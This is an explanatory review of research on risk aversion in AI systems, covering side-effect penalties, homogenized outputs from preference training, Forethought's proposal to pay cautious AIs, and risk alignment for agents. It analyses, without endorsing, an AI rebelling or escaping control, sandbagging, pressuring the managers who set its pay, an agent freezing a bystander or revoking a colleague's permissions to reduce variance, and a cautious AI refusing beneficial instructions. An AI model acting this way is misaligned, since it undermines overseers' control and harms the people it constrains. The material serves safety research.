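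### Attainable utility and the pull towards doing nothing

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed, replaces reachable states with a list of auxiliary goals. The penalty for action a in state s is

β · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value means that the agent pays for becoming more able to achieve these goals as well as for becoming less able, which discourages it from gathering power. The choice of baseline still matters. In the 2018 sushi game, agents with an attainable-utility penalty and the starting-state baseline also took the food.

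The goals in this formula are the agent's own, so a person's loss counts only if it affects what the agent could do. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an agent should instead consider the wellbeing and agency of others, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adapts reachability and attainable utility to measure what people can achieve.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that in environments highly sensitive to the agent's actions, almost anything the agent does leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the penalty falls on harmless and harmful actions alike. If the penalty weight β is large, the agent does nothing, but a β small enough to let it work may no longer prevent real harm. A designer who lowers β step by step may therefore go straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one. Agents that predict better have a stronger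 incentive to do nothing, because they foresee more of the consequences of each action.

Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic systems such as the weather, but being around people may be similar. A robot that holds a door for someone may change whom that person meets next and how they spend the afternoon. If the penalty counts all of this, the agent does best by withdrawing. One remedy Lindner and colleagues suggest is for the agent to ask its designer for guidance when the penalty is large.

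### Tests with simulated bystanders and language models

Leaving people alone can also be the wrong response. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a side-effect penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline in a game where a simulated person is trapped in a vat. The agent can free the person by smashing the vat, but its task reward is only for reaching a goal quickly. When the vat stood on the shortest path, agents without the penalty freed the person in 98.7% of games because they smashed through it on the way to the goal. Agents with the penalty did so in 0.3%. Because the person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, the agent is penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving them there. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation raised the rescue rate above 99% in all four layouts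 with a trapped person.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that reachability measures can miss harm to people, because a state may remain reachable even when a bystander's actions no longer affect it. They trained assistants to help a simulated user in small grids that also contained a simulated bystander, then measured how much the bystander's moves affected what happened next, compared with a grid in which the assistant acted at random.

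An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 58% of layouts when it could move any box, and in 96% when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. A second assistant, rewarded for the user's control over future states, reduced the bystander's influence in only 27% of layouts when it could freeze them. Its reward calculation already treated the bystander's movements as random, so it had less to gain by stopping them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Neither assistant had a side-effect penalty or a variance penalty.

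Side effects are already common among language-model agents, which use tools such as email and calendars to carry out tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized actions, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs, but it did not test a penalty. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for specified harmful actions and reports about a sixfold reduction on a benchmark of computer commands. Penalizing specified actions requires no baseline, so it avoids the sushi problem, but designers must again list what the agent must not do.

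In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by comparing several overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default. They report violation rates close to the limits they set. Their tests used programming tasks and text games, so the results don't show how such an agent would treat people working alongside it. The choice of baseline would also matter when an agent works with people. If an office agent compared a shared folder with its contents at the start of the day, it would be penalized when a colleague permanently deleted an old draft, and it could avoid the penalty by removing the colleague's permission to delete files.

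## Writing assistants: homogenization without a risk-averse objective

An office agent can force a colleague to be more predictable by removing their permission to delete files. People can ignore a writing assistant's suggestions, but those who use the same assistant may still end up writing alike. If this happens when the assistant's training doesn't penalize variable returns, homogenization alone is not evidence that a system is risk-averse.

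Most writing assistants now run on large language models, which learn to continue text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers have claimed that different models give similar answers, that people's texts become more alike when they write with a model, and that people's ideas become more alike too. The evidence is much stronger for the claim about models than for the claim about people's ideas.

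### Preference training without a risk term

Once a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, R. Developers then train the language model to maximize

E[R] − β·KL(π, π₀).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before this stage, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀. β sets the weight of the KL penalty and is not a coefficient of risk aversion. No term in the formula depends on the variance of R.

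*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, and at the optimum the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β·[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + constant = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose a model writes brisk and chatty emails equally often, and the reward model scores the brisk ones 1.0 and the chatty ones 1.2. With β = 0.1, chatty emails become e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4 times, as common as brisk ones, and their share rises from 50% to about 88%. With β = 0.01, the ratio is e²⁰, almost 500 million to one, so the brisk style practically disappears.

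GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that commonly used settings tend to favour a single kind of answer. They also point out that if two styles score the same, training doesn't change their ratio, so a style that starts out rare stays rare however small β is.

To see what risk aversion would add, subtract λ·Var(R) from the objective and recalculate:

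| Objective | Brisk | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward minus the KL penalty | 12% | 88% |
| The same, with a variance penalty (λ = 1) | 9% | 91% |
| The same variance penalty, when scores for chatty emails are erratic (variance 0.1) | 23% | 77% |

Maximizing the average raises the chatty style's share by 38 percentage points, and the variance penalty adds only three more. In the last row, the penalty increases variety because it reduces the favourite's advantage. Risk aversion can therefore narrow or widen the range of a model's outputs, depending on which answers have more variable scores.

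*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the narrowing to the average-reward objective, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that common answers receive less reward. Without a KL penalty, answers then appear in proportion to their original rewards, so the two styles would appear 45% and 55% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely.

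The difference between two scores may just reflect disagreement among users. Suppose 60% of them score a chatty email 1 and a brisk one 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the same gap as before, so the majority gets its style in 88% of emails. Both styles' scores have a variance of 0.24, so a variance penalty would hardly favour either. The minority rarely gets its style because the model maximizes the average score across users without information about which style each one prefers.

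### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known study of this is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reported two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. To measure similarity, it converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets of answers.

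Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original study's models. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones. But weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the old answers, so they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two clusters. The newer models' metaphors for most of eleven other topics were more varied, which suggests that time was an unusually favourable example.

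Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. *Artificial Hivemind* reported 61.2% for all pairs of answers to the same prompt, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

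Neither paper has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids similarity scores by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as to name a tree or a tool, with eight tries for each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

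This study does compare models with people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories for which records exist of what people name. Word frequency doesn't explain this concentration. If models picked from the observed answers in proportion to how common each word is, their top answer would average 12% of answers, but it averages 63%. This is strong evidence that models share defaults, though naming a tree is very different from writing an essay.

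### Where training loses the variety

Preference training can narrow a model's outputs, but an earlier stage of training often narrows them more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an openly published family of models, through its training. After learning from general text, two versions learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then from rewards for answers a program could check. A third version, RL-Zero, went from general text directly to the rewards. The table shows the change in the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the original model's average.

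| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that had all three stages, the largest loss of diversity came from imitation, which uses no rewards. Think imitated only two other models. Instruct started from Think's imitation stage, trained on answers from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method, although the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

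Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. A judging model rated stories by the final Think and Instruct models above the original model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the vocabulary became more varied.

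Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing back further, to base models, which have learned only from general text. When they gave the base version of Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence about time, it compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. Two other base models settled on a thief.

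Fortier and colleagues also trained the base model on about a thousand examples, none of which contained a metaphor for time, and it still used one metaphor, the river, more often than any other. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the river remained the most common metaphor, at 48%. They conclude that imitation can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is a little too strong, because in their follow-up the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. They fine-tuned only one base model and tested only metaphors, on five topics. Still, their results suggest that the shared defaults exist before any developer rewards an answer.

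Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover the variety. Karouzos and colleagues say that changes at the time of use are not enough, but they tested only one, switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers whose idea a labelling model could identify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. So better prompts can make the most common idea less common, but they may not bring many new ideas.

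### What happens to people's texts and ideas

A model's most common answer reaches a finished text only if the writer accepts it. Early experiments, using models that are now several generations old, suggested that writers often do. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without InstructGPT, an early model trained on preferences. Using the model reduced the variety of words and concepts and made different authors' essays more alike. Parikh cites a 2024 experiment in which writers who had help from GPT-4 wrote better stories that were more alike, and another in which people's ideas converged without their noticing.

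A newer study, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026), measured similarity in wording separately from similarity in ideas. It analysed 61,565 programs published from 2019 to mid-2026 for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. Burtch compared programs within each contest, using one measure that counts shared pieces of code and another that uses a model trained to recognize what code is meant to do. In a check with artificial programs, the first measure grouped those that used the same names, and the second grouped those that used the same method.

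The convergence is clear in how programmers choose a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and by May 2026, 91.9% of programs with a seed used it. The share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 1.2 points a month afterward. Burtch gives the later rate as 0.9 points, but in the paper's regression that figure is the increase in the rate.

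After ChatGPT's release, code submitted to the same contest also became more alike in wording. The average distance in wording between programs fell by about 0.0017 a month from 0.78, a total drop of roughly 9% by mid-2026. Distance in approach showed no statistically significant change. The same pattern appeared among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it. Variable names and data-loading routines converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge.

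Burtch explains that people decide what matters to them and leave the rest to the assistant. Someone who asks for a particular algorithm may not mention the random seed, and the assistant picks the same one for everyone. This suggests that ideas would also converge if people stopped caring about the method or trusted the assistant to choose it. Kaggle rewards contestants for beating others, which gives them more reason to keep thinking for themselves than a programmer has when fixing a routine bug at work.

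The finding about approach is less firm than the one about wording. The uncertainty range for its monthly trend includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. Approaches were also more similar in contests with more AI-written code, as estimated from the style of the comments. Each additional ten percentage points of AI-written code was associated with a drop in distance of 0.017 in wording (about 2.2% of its starting level) and 0.009 in approach (about 1.6%). However, the number of independent directions the approaches covered did not decline. Approaches may have converged slightly, but the study gives no sign of the collapse that the code alone might suggest. Burtch also cites a 2026 randomized trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas.

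Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the opposite in models, whose stories became more alike in meaning but not in vocabulary. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast is a reason not to infer what people will do from what a model does on its own.

### A language model trained to be risk-averse

No study appears to have trained a language model with a risk-averse objective and then measured whether its answers to the same prompt, or its users' texts, become more alike. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much caution can reduce diversity in uses such as creative writing, and give this as a reason to make risk aversion adjustable. Jiang and colleagues indirectly support the link between caution and lower diversity, since they use risk-seeking training to move a model away from the few answers it already favours.

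*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early model, to finish film reviews positively and online comments politely, using either average reward or CVaR. They measured diversity as the number of different words and short phrases divided by the length of the text. On film reviews, single words scored 0.887 with average reward and 0.874 with CVaR, and pairs of words scored 0.966 with both. On the other two tasks, the single-word score also dropped slightly with CVaR, while pairs of words were about as varied or more so. But this measures repetition within a text, so a model that gave every user the same well-written paragraph would score highly.

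Their results on sentiment may be more revealing. The method updates the model only on the lowest-scoring answers in a batch. Because each batch mixes answers to different prompts, the method treats differences in difficulty between people's prompts as risk, which Liu and colleagues' version does not. For reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 with untrained GPT-2, −1.16 with ordinary preference training and −0.44 with CVaR, though results varied a good deal between training runs. In one example, the opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic".

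Both training methods rewarded positive reviews, but risk aversion concentrated the pressure to be cheerful on the most negative writers. If people used a risk-averse model to finish their reviews, the harshest critics would probably sound more like everyone else. The experiment didn't test this, since the review openings came from a dataset and no reviewer saw the result.

Even this model had no incentive to make people write more predictable openings, because its prompts came from a fixed dataset, like the departure times in the car example. Training on long conversations with real users, where the model's answer can change the user's next request, could create that incentive.

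### Shared and personalized assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens when people adapt to an assistant over time. Each author has a preferred style, described by how often they use certain words and constructions, and moves towards a mixture of that style and the assistant's. Let k be the weight on the assistant's style. If everyone has the same k and uses the same assistant, the distance between any two authors shrinks to

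1 − k

times the distance between their preferred styles. Retraining the assistant on its users' writing moves the style that they converge towards but leaves this fraction unchanged.

With personalized assistants, let ρ be the share of each assistant's feedback that comes from its own user instead of from everyone. The fraction is then

(1 − k) / (1 − ρk).

With k = 0.8, authors who share an assistant keep 20% of their original distance from one another. With personalized assistants, they keep 33% at ρ = 0.5 and all of it at ρ = 1, because each assistant comes to write like its owner. In simulations with 100 authors, final diversity rose from 0.057 with no personalization to 0.171 with full personalization.

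The model also suggests why people might homogenize themselves. Authors gain from writing in the standard style, because readers find it clear, but lose some of their own voice. They also value standing out. When one author moves towards the standard, everyone else stands out less, but the author has no reason to take that into account. Suppose a shared assistant with no objective sets the standard, and the weights on clarity, voice and standing out are 2, 1 and 1. Under Thejaswi and colleagues' formulas, each author moves halfway to the standard, although authors as a group would be better off if nobody moved. Diversity, measured by squared distance, falls to a quarter of its original level.

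All of this is theory and simulation, and nobody has estimated k or ρ from real writers. The model covers style but not ideas. It also gives each author a fixed preferred style, which may make personalization look better than it is. A real person's style changes, and an assistant trained on last year's emails could pull them back toward their old style. People would then still differ from one another, but each person's style would change less over time.

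Personalization has a simpler benefit in the earlier example, where users disagree about chatty emails. Once the assistant knows which style a user prefers, the gap between the two styles' scores for that user is 1 instead of 0.2, and the assistant writes nearly every email in the preferred style. Across all users, the mix returns to 60% and 40%. Each person sees less variety than before, but users differ more from one another, as with Spotify's podcast recommendations.

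But the assistant has to find out what people want, and they may not know. In a preliminary study for *PersonaMail*, eight people wrote delicate emails with existing tools, and several struggled to describe the tone they wanted. One always replaced the opening "I hope this message finds you well", but no tool saved this preference. Yao and colleagues built an assistant that asks about the relationship and the situation, lets users adjust one part of an email at a time, and saves what worked. In a test with 16 people, users rated its drafts 5.8 out of 7, versus 4.3 for a standard interface, and finished later emails 42% faster. The test did not measure whether different users' emails became less alike.

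Changing a model's personality may also leave its defaults in place. In Parikh's census, models tuned to play a persona gave more unusual answers than models from the large American labs, but most of that difference came from random sampling. When Parikh made every model give its most probable answer, the persona-tuned models' answers moved back towards the rest.

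## Proposals to build risk-averse AI agents

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should consider deliberately making their most advanced systems cautious. They worry that a future AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers never intended, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it pursued that goal openly, people would modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by trying to escape their control. They suggest paying the AI so that it has something to lose.

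### Why a small payment could be enough

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, it will turn down any offer below half the universe. Forethought therefore wants companies to train AIs for which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, the first $100 is worth 0.63 and the second adds only 0.23. No fortune is worth more than 1. An AI that maximizes the average of u ranks its options exactly as the exponential objective does, with wealth in place of the return and α in place of β. The caution applies to money and other resources the AI controls, whereas the earlier objectives applied it to the return.

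Now suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it a promised x dollars for cooperating. If they don't pay, or if a rebellion fails, it gets nothing. It cooperates when

0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would do. Spread over the future with a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying tens to thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because such AIs might deserve fair pay.

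A company doesn't have to set α, the AI's level of risk aversion, exactly. If α is a ten-thousandth of its value in the example, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but the company can still buy its cooperation for $3.94 million. If α is too high, the AI may prefer a small, likely theft to a larger, less certain payment. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10, the AI in the example cooperates, but it would try to steal the $10 if α were above about 0.07.

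No payment will deter an AI from rebelling if it thinks a rebellion is clearly more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful AIs, and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs will have helped make them safe.

### Keeping the AI useful

Forethought argues that an AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe could still run a business, because it is risk-averse only about its own resources. Most hedge-fund traders are also cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. A company could pay an AI in the same way. Diminishing utility also doesn't imply that a richer AI would work less, since the utility function describes only its choices between gambles.

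Payment might also discourage sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Suppose people want an AI to complete a task that would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, but the risk-averse one would do it for about $2.

Safety research is harder to buy because people may not be able to tell good work from bad. Forethought suggests delaying part of the payment until they can. A five-year delay raises the required payment from $394 to about $633, and the AI has to trust people for those five years to pay it.

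Humans may also ignore an AI's good advice. In an online discussion of the proposal, Thornley considers an AI that faces a 99% chance of catastrophe if it advises honestly, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which it has achieved nothing if it rebels. Honesty can still be the better choice if the AI has at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" some success before the catastrophe, for instance by making a few paperclips.

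### Training for caution about money

The simplest training methods reward a model for cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Forethought also proposes letting models choose between lotteries with small real prizes, and paying them during ordinary training. Leaving out discounting, the payment for a reward r is

P = −(1/α)·log(1 − b·r·e^(αA)),

where A is the AI's wealth so far and b sets the size of the payments. With α = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the first reward of 1 comes with $10.54 and the second with $11.78. Each payment raises u by exactly 0.1, so whatever earns the highest average return also earns the highest average utility. Training of this kind does not penalize variable returns, so people whose behaviour makes the return vary add no risk penalty.

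The exact match is also a weakness, because if the money and the reward always favour the same behaviour, training can't distinguish a model that cares about money from one that cares only about reward. The method also teaches nothing about risk in tasks where the return can take only two values, because the option most likely to succeed is then the best choice under any attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

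Companies can't train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. After training on low stakes, it did so about 70% of the time with the two best methods and 52% with another. Steering the model's internal activity without retraining it gave 39%. The effect also appeared in models from two other families.

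This is encouraging evidence that the attitude can spread, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that still fails to cooperate in three cases out of ten is not a reliable safeguard. The model was also only told about the astronomical stakes and had no real opportunity to seize anything.

### Objections from warning shots, welfare and variance

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AIs risk-averse would prevent "warning shots", the failed early rebellions that might alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI could instead accept payment for showing compelling evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would avoid the damage of a rebellion. Such evidence would help researchers, though politicians might take evidence from a deal inside a company less seriously than an attempted takeover.

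Risk aversion can also lead an AI to act against people. Forethought warns that an AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out fates worse than extinction. Risk aversion would be the cause of this extreme constraint on people, since a risk-neutral AI would weigh the tiny risk against the likely benefit. Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits.

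The objection closest to the car example is about the variance that people cause. An AI that spends its wages on paperclips slightly changes where people go and whom they meet. Over time, different people are born, start different companies and make different numbers of paperclips. If the AI took over, the total number of paperclips would no longer depend on these people, so a risk-averse AI would have a reason to rebel.

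Forethought calculates that this reason is very weak. In its example, a successful rebellion yields 1,000 extra paperclips. Without variance from people, the AI cooperates if its pay buys about 392.95 paperclips. With unlimited variance, 393.18 is enough. Rebelling leaves the AI with nothing 50% of the time, and cooperating does so 49% of the time. The worst outcome for the AI is to have nothing in a world that is also going badly. Extra variance makes that outcome worse, so it counts slightly more against rebelling.

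The result depends on that one-point difference. If the AI thought a rebellion had a 60% chance of success but still expected payment only 51% of the time, more variance would strengthen its reason to rebel. The calculation also assumes that the AI can escape the variance only by taking over, not by making the few people it depends on more predictable.

### A stake in people keeping their word

A paid AI depends on people in another way, because somebody has to pay it. The following calculation is an invented illustration and not part of Forethought's argument. Let a payment be worth 0.95 to the AI, a successful rebellion 1 and nothing 0. With α = 0.01, a payment of about $300 has this value. A rebellion succeeds with probability 0.6. If people keep their promise to pay with probability q, the AI cooperates only when

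0.95q > 0.6, or q > 0.63.

A bigger payment hardly helps, because even an unlimited one lowers the threshold only to 0.6.

| How often people keep the promise | Value of cooperating | Variance if the AI cooperates | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.95 | 0 | Cooperates |
| 80% of the time | 0.76 | 0.14 | Cooperates |
| 60% of the time | 0.57 | 0.22 | Rebels |
| Never | 0 | 0 | Rebels |

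The AI cooperates with people who always pay but not with people who never pay, even though both groups are equally predictable. It therefore has a stake in people keeping their word rather than in their being predictable in general. Their behavior can otherwise be erratic, as long as it doesn't affect whether the AI gets paid.

Risk aversion gives the AI a stake in whether people pay. $300 is worth practically nothing to a risk-neutral AI with a good chance of gaining control of the universe, so it hardly matters to that AI whether people pay. But such an AI would rebel, so removing the risk aversion would make people less safe.

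Forethought's proposal discusses at length how people can make their promises to AIs credible. They can pay AIs during training to build up a record of paying, adopt honesty policies, or set up a trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. The most far-reaching option is that AIs could get the right to own property and sign contracts. With all these measures, people choose to make themselves more reliable. The proposal does not discuss an AI that acts to make people more reliable.

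The same arithmetic suggests when an AI might interfere with the people who pay it. Suppose people pay the AI as promised 70% of the time, and it could raise this to 90% by pressuring the managers who decide its pay. If they catch it, it gets nothing. The pressure improves its chance of being paid if the chance of being caught is below about 22%. If people already pay 98% of the time, the chance of being caught would have to be below 2%, even if the pressure worked perfectly. An AI therefore has little to gain by interfering with a company that has a good record of paying. The AI could also ask for part of the money in advance, which would protect its pay without pressuring anyone.

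The size of the wage matters too. At 10 cents a day, about half of the $394 in present value comes from payments more than seven years away, so the AI has to believe the company will still be paying then. At $10 a day, it would receive $394 in about 40 days.

### Whose attitude to risk should an agent follow?

The AI in Forethought's proposal is cautious with its own money, but an agent can also take risks with other people's money, such as when it invests a user's savings. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk such an agent should follow. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developer chose, though the user may be able to pick from several tools.

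In one example, two people give the same ratings to two restaurants, scoring a popular new one more than twice as highly as a dull one. Each has a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and is certain of one at the dull restaurant. They agree on these odds, but one tries for the new restaurant and the other chooses the dull one. An agent that knew only their restaurant ratings would therefore get one of the bookings wrong.

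The case for copying the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the agent represents them, such as by sending messages in their name. The case also depends on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The adviser has still harmed the client if the client minds the gamble itself, but not if caution is only a way to get money.

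One argument against having agents copy their users' attitudes to risk is that this can endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a user who hates being late and whose car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to be sure of arriving on time. The car is risk-averse about arriving late, so it drives recklessly around everyone else. Developers may therefore want to limit which attitudes an agent can copy.

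Measuring a user's attitude to risk is also difficult. People's choices between hypothetical lotteries predict their actual behavior poorly, and those choices change with the method and the size of the stakes. What people say about their general attitude to risk is more reliable but less precise. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes, either as the final method or as a starting point for learning more.

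### The case for a cautious default

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that if a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, the agent should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need it to get the seatbelts repaired and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to ride without them.

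They object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of denying them gains. They reproduce an investment firm's figures to show how large the second harm can be. From 1970 to 2014, a hypothetical $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss was 14% in the first and 44% in the second. An agent that put a bold investor in the conservative portfolio would have spared them the deeper loss but cost them more than half their final wealth.

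A cautious agent also gives up more when it makes many decisions. Another example from Clatterbuck and colleagues is a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse this bet once but accept it a hundred times. The average gain is $125 per bet, not the $250 that Clatterbuck and colleagues report, but the chance of losing money overall still falls from 50% on one bet to about 7% on a hundred. An agent that applied its user's caution to each bet separately would refuse all of them. Forethought recommends a utility function designed to work this way, so that an AI that dislikes each independent gamble also dislikes the whole set. This is reassuring when the gambles are rebellions, but it would be a poor way to manage a user's savings.

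### One default for users who differ

A cautious default would suit many people but far from all. In a classic experiment described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes and other conditions. The rest were risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The table shows what agents of different designs would do for three hypothetical users who would put 30%, 60% and 80% of their savings into stocks, as in the conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

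| The agent's design | Cautious user | Moderate user | Bold user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies each user | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Goes halfway to a cautious default | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| Uses one cautious default | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uses one bold default | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If all agents have the same default level of risk aversion, users take the same risks through their agents, although none of them has changed their mind about risk. This homogenization can happen without any incentive to constrain people, since the agent gains nothing from it. Partly adjusting the agent to each user preserves some of the differences between users, as it does with a shared writing assistant.

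A bold default makes investments just as uniform as a cautious one, so the uniformity comes from sharing a default, not from caution. Caution does make users' results more alike. If every agent takes a sure $40, every user ends up with $40, but if every agent takes an even chance of $100 or nothing, with a separate coin toss for each user, about half the users get $100 and the rest get nothing.

Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that this would concentrate power. If a few companies and models dominate, they will in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. Offering several agents with different attitudes to risk would preserve some variety, if users understood the differences and made their own choice.

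### How cautious are current models?

Language models have attitudes to risk, whether or not their developers chose them. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models on economic decisions and found that each model's attitude was stable but that attitudes differed between models. Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. The added caution persisted when the researchers tried to change it with prompts, and it affected the models' economic forecasts.

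That persistence is a problem for calibration, because the easiest way to use a person's description of themselves is to tell the agent how much risk to take. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could match the risk attitudes of different personas. The models did reasonably well in simple situations but worse in complex ones. An agent might therefore match its user's attitude when booking a restaurant but fall back on its own when planning their retirement, where the difference matters more.

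Models differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people in a matched experiment, and found that models built for step-by-step reasoning chose differently from conversational ones. Two users with the same attitude to risk could therefore get different decisions because they use different kinds of model.

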